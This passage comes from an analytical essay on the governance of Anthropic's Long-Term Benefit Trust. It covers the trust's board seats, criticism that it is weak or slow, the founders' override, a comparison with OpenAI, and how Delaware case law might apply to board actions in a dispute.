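Unless the charter forbids written consents, the Trust could have filled the vacant seat in a day, because it holds the only Class T share and its trustees can elect a director by signing a consent. By default, the three remaining Trust-elected directors could also have filled the seat. Nobody took the board majority away from the Trust, and the Trust had more than four months to restore it.

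(The Trust had a separate vacancy among its own five trustees. Lichtenberg named four in October 2026: Shah, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. With four trustees, the Trust itself could split evenly over whom to elect.)

### Too weak, or too slow?

Critics have worried since at least 2024 that the Trust has no real power. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay of May 2024, argues that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. If investors can abolish the Trust, the trustees may avoid any decision that would provoke them, and outsiders would not see the pressure. The thresholds published a few weeks later partly answered this concern, since 85% of the vote is hard to collect. Even so,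 according to the June post on the charter, most of the stockholders' power was probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

The Trust has also been slow to use the powers it clearly has. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic announced Kreps only in May 2024. Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and both seats stayed empty for a time. Kreps's board seat also stayed vacant for a long time after Kreps resigned. Any one of these delays might have a good explanation, such as difficulty finding a qualified person with no financial conflict. Together they suggest that the trustees did not think they might need a board majority at short notice.

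Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Christiano had that background in 2023, but none of the four trustees Lichtenberg named is mainly known for work on AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors, but it is harder to judge how well those directors handle an unfamiliar technical danger. The trustees would have to rely on advice, some of it from the company they oversee.

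The Trust also gets little notice. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify it five calendar days before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the voting power. By comparison, California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of major changes at OpenAI. Five days might be enough for trustees who already agree on what to do and have all their directors in place.

Anthropic defended the override mainly by arguing that nobody gets a new institution like this right on the first attempt. Trustees choose their own successors, have no money at stake and don't answer to voters. If they became careless or a faction captured them, and no one could overrule them, the company would be stuck with them. Anthropic raised the thresholds over time because it expected to learn from experience and expected the stakes to grow.

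This is a good argument for having an override, but it does not show who should hold it. Before the public offering, outside investors had a substantial share of the votes. The override now seems to belong mainly to the founders and employees. Two founders run the company, and the other employees work for them. The Trust's directors are supposed to be able to dismiss the chief executive, but he and three other founders, with enough staff support, may be able to take away the Trust's power to elect directors.

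The founders may well care more about the mission than outside investors do, and Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped" to look after it. If that is right, an override is safer with them than with investors. It would then protect the mission from bad trustees, but much less from the founders' own mistakes, which an independent trust is partly meant to guard against.

(Anthropic also has fewer independent checks on its other seats than most public companies. KSL reports that the Trust's right to elect most directors makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.)

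### The comparison with OpenAI

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, compare the two companies and prefer Anthropic's arrangement. In their view, both companies have a built-in conflict because each takes money from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. Trustees or directors who use that power may hurt investors and defeat their own aims, as happened at Ben & Jerry's and, they argue, at OpenAI in 2023. They see Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", as a sensible protection against that.

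| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which directors does it choose? | All of them | A majority |
| Who chooses its members? | Its own directors | The trustees, after consulting the company |
| Do its members also run the company's board? | Most do | None of the four trustees named in October 2026 was a director |
| Does it have a financial stake? | Yes, 26% of the equity in October 2025 | No |
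| Who outside it can intervene? | Two attorneys general, and stockholders in a limited way | The founders and employees, probably, and those who can enforce the Trust |

Fried told Gioino that he expects trustees to push the company in a certain direction but to back off when investors strongly object. He sees this as the arrangement's strength, while the 2024 critics described much the same behaviour as its weakness. The disagreement is mostly about which failure is more likely or more harmful. Some people expect trustees to overreach and want them to fear removal, while others expect commercial pressure to overwhelm safety and want trustees who can resist nearly everyone.

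There is too little evidence to choose between them. Fried and Reiter had only three companies to study, and Anthropic's Trust had not yet gone through a serious dispute. Their comparison also predates the founders' share. An investor who relied on the kill switch in May 2026 would now need the founders' support to use it, so Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic applies less well to the company that went public in November.

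Anthropic resembles OpenAI more closely in the role of its employees than the paper's description of investors suggests. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they reversed the board's decision to fire the chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees can also resign, and they have a formal vote on some matters. A Trust that wanted to replace a popular chief executive would need to persuade them, whatever the charter provides.

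### What *Schnell* and *Coster* could reach

A judge would have little reason to set aside most of these arrangements in themselves, because they are in the charter and people who bought shares in the offering could read about them first. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking its stockholders to approve the founders' share, and nobody was publicly fighting for board seats at the time. Both facts make this case very different from one in which a board gives itself new votes just before an election it expects to lose.

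The cases would matter if someone used a power to change the result of a particular dispute.

| Action | Was it agreed in advance? | How a judge might review it |
|---|---|---|
| The founders elect the directors whom the Trust does not | Yes | Lightly, as an ordinary vote by a controlling holder |
| Staggered terms begin when the Class F share ends | Yes | Not at all, unless directors choose who gets the longest terms during a contest |
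| The founders and employees vote to override the Trust | Yes, if the charter provides for it | For deliberate or reckless harm, and for coercion of the employees |
| The board adds seats and hurries to fill one while the Trust has a vacancy | No | Under *Coster* |
| The board issues extra Class E stock to supporters before an override vote | No | Under *Coster* |
| The trustees leave a board seat empty | No | Mainly under trust law |

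The sudden enlargement is the clearest case. Suppose the Trust's three directors are about to be joined by a fourth who will vote to replace the chief executive. The other three directors use the chief executive's tie-breaking vote to expand the board to nine, and have the founders fill a seat that night. When the Trust objects, they answer that it can fill two seats whenever it likes. The Trust still has the legal right to a majority of the seats. But *Liquid Audio* protects a stockholder's effective influence as well as the right to vote, and the directors would have to explain why they could not wait a day for the Trust to act.

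Issuing Class E stock to friendly employees would resemble the sale to Bonnell at UIP. The directors might have a good reason, such as a hiring programme that had always included the stock, but they would still have to show that this was their actual reason and that they did no more than was necessary. Issuing the stock to a few hundred carefully chosen people in the week before an override vote would be very hard to defend.

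An override that follows the charter exactly is harder to challenge. The founders would be using their own votes, so they would owe only the lighter duty that Laster described in *Sears Hometown*. *Schnell* might still apply if managers had misled the employees or threatened their jobs. Without such evidence, a judge would probably hold that the Trust had accepted its stock on the charter's terms.

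The trustees can go directly to court, which the public cannot do at OpenAI. The Trust is a stockholder, so it can use section 225 to ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly sits on the board. Any public investor with a single Class A share can do the same. Waiting is risky for both, because after *Moelis* a judge may treat even a serious breach of the rules as only voidable, and delay can bar a challenge to a voidable act.
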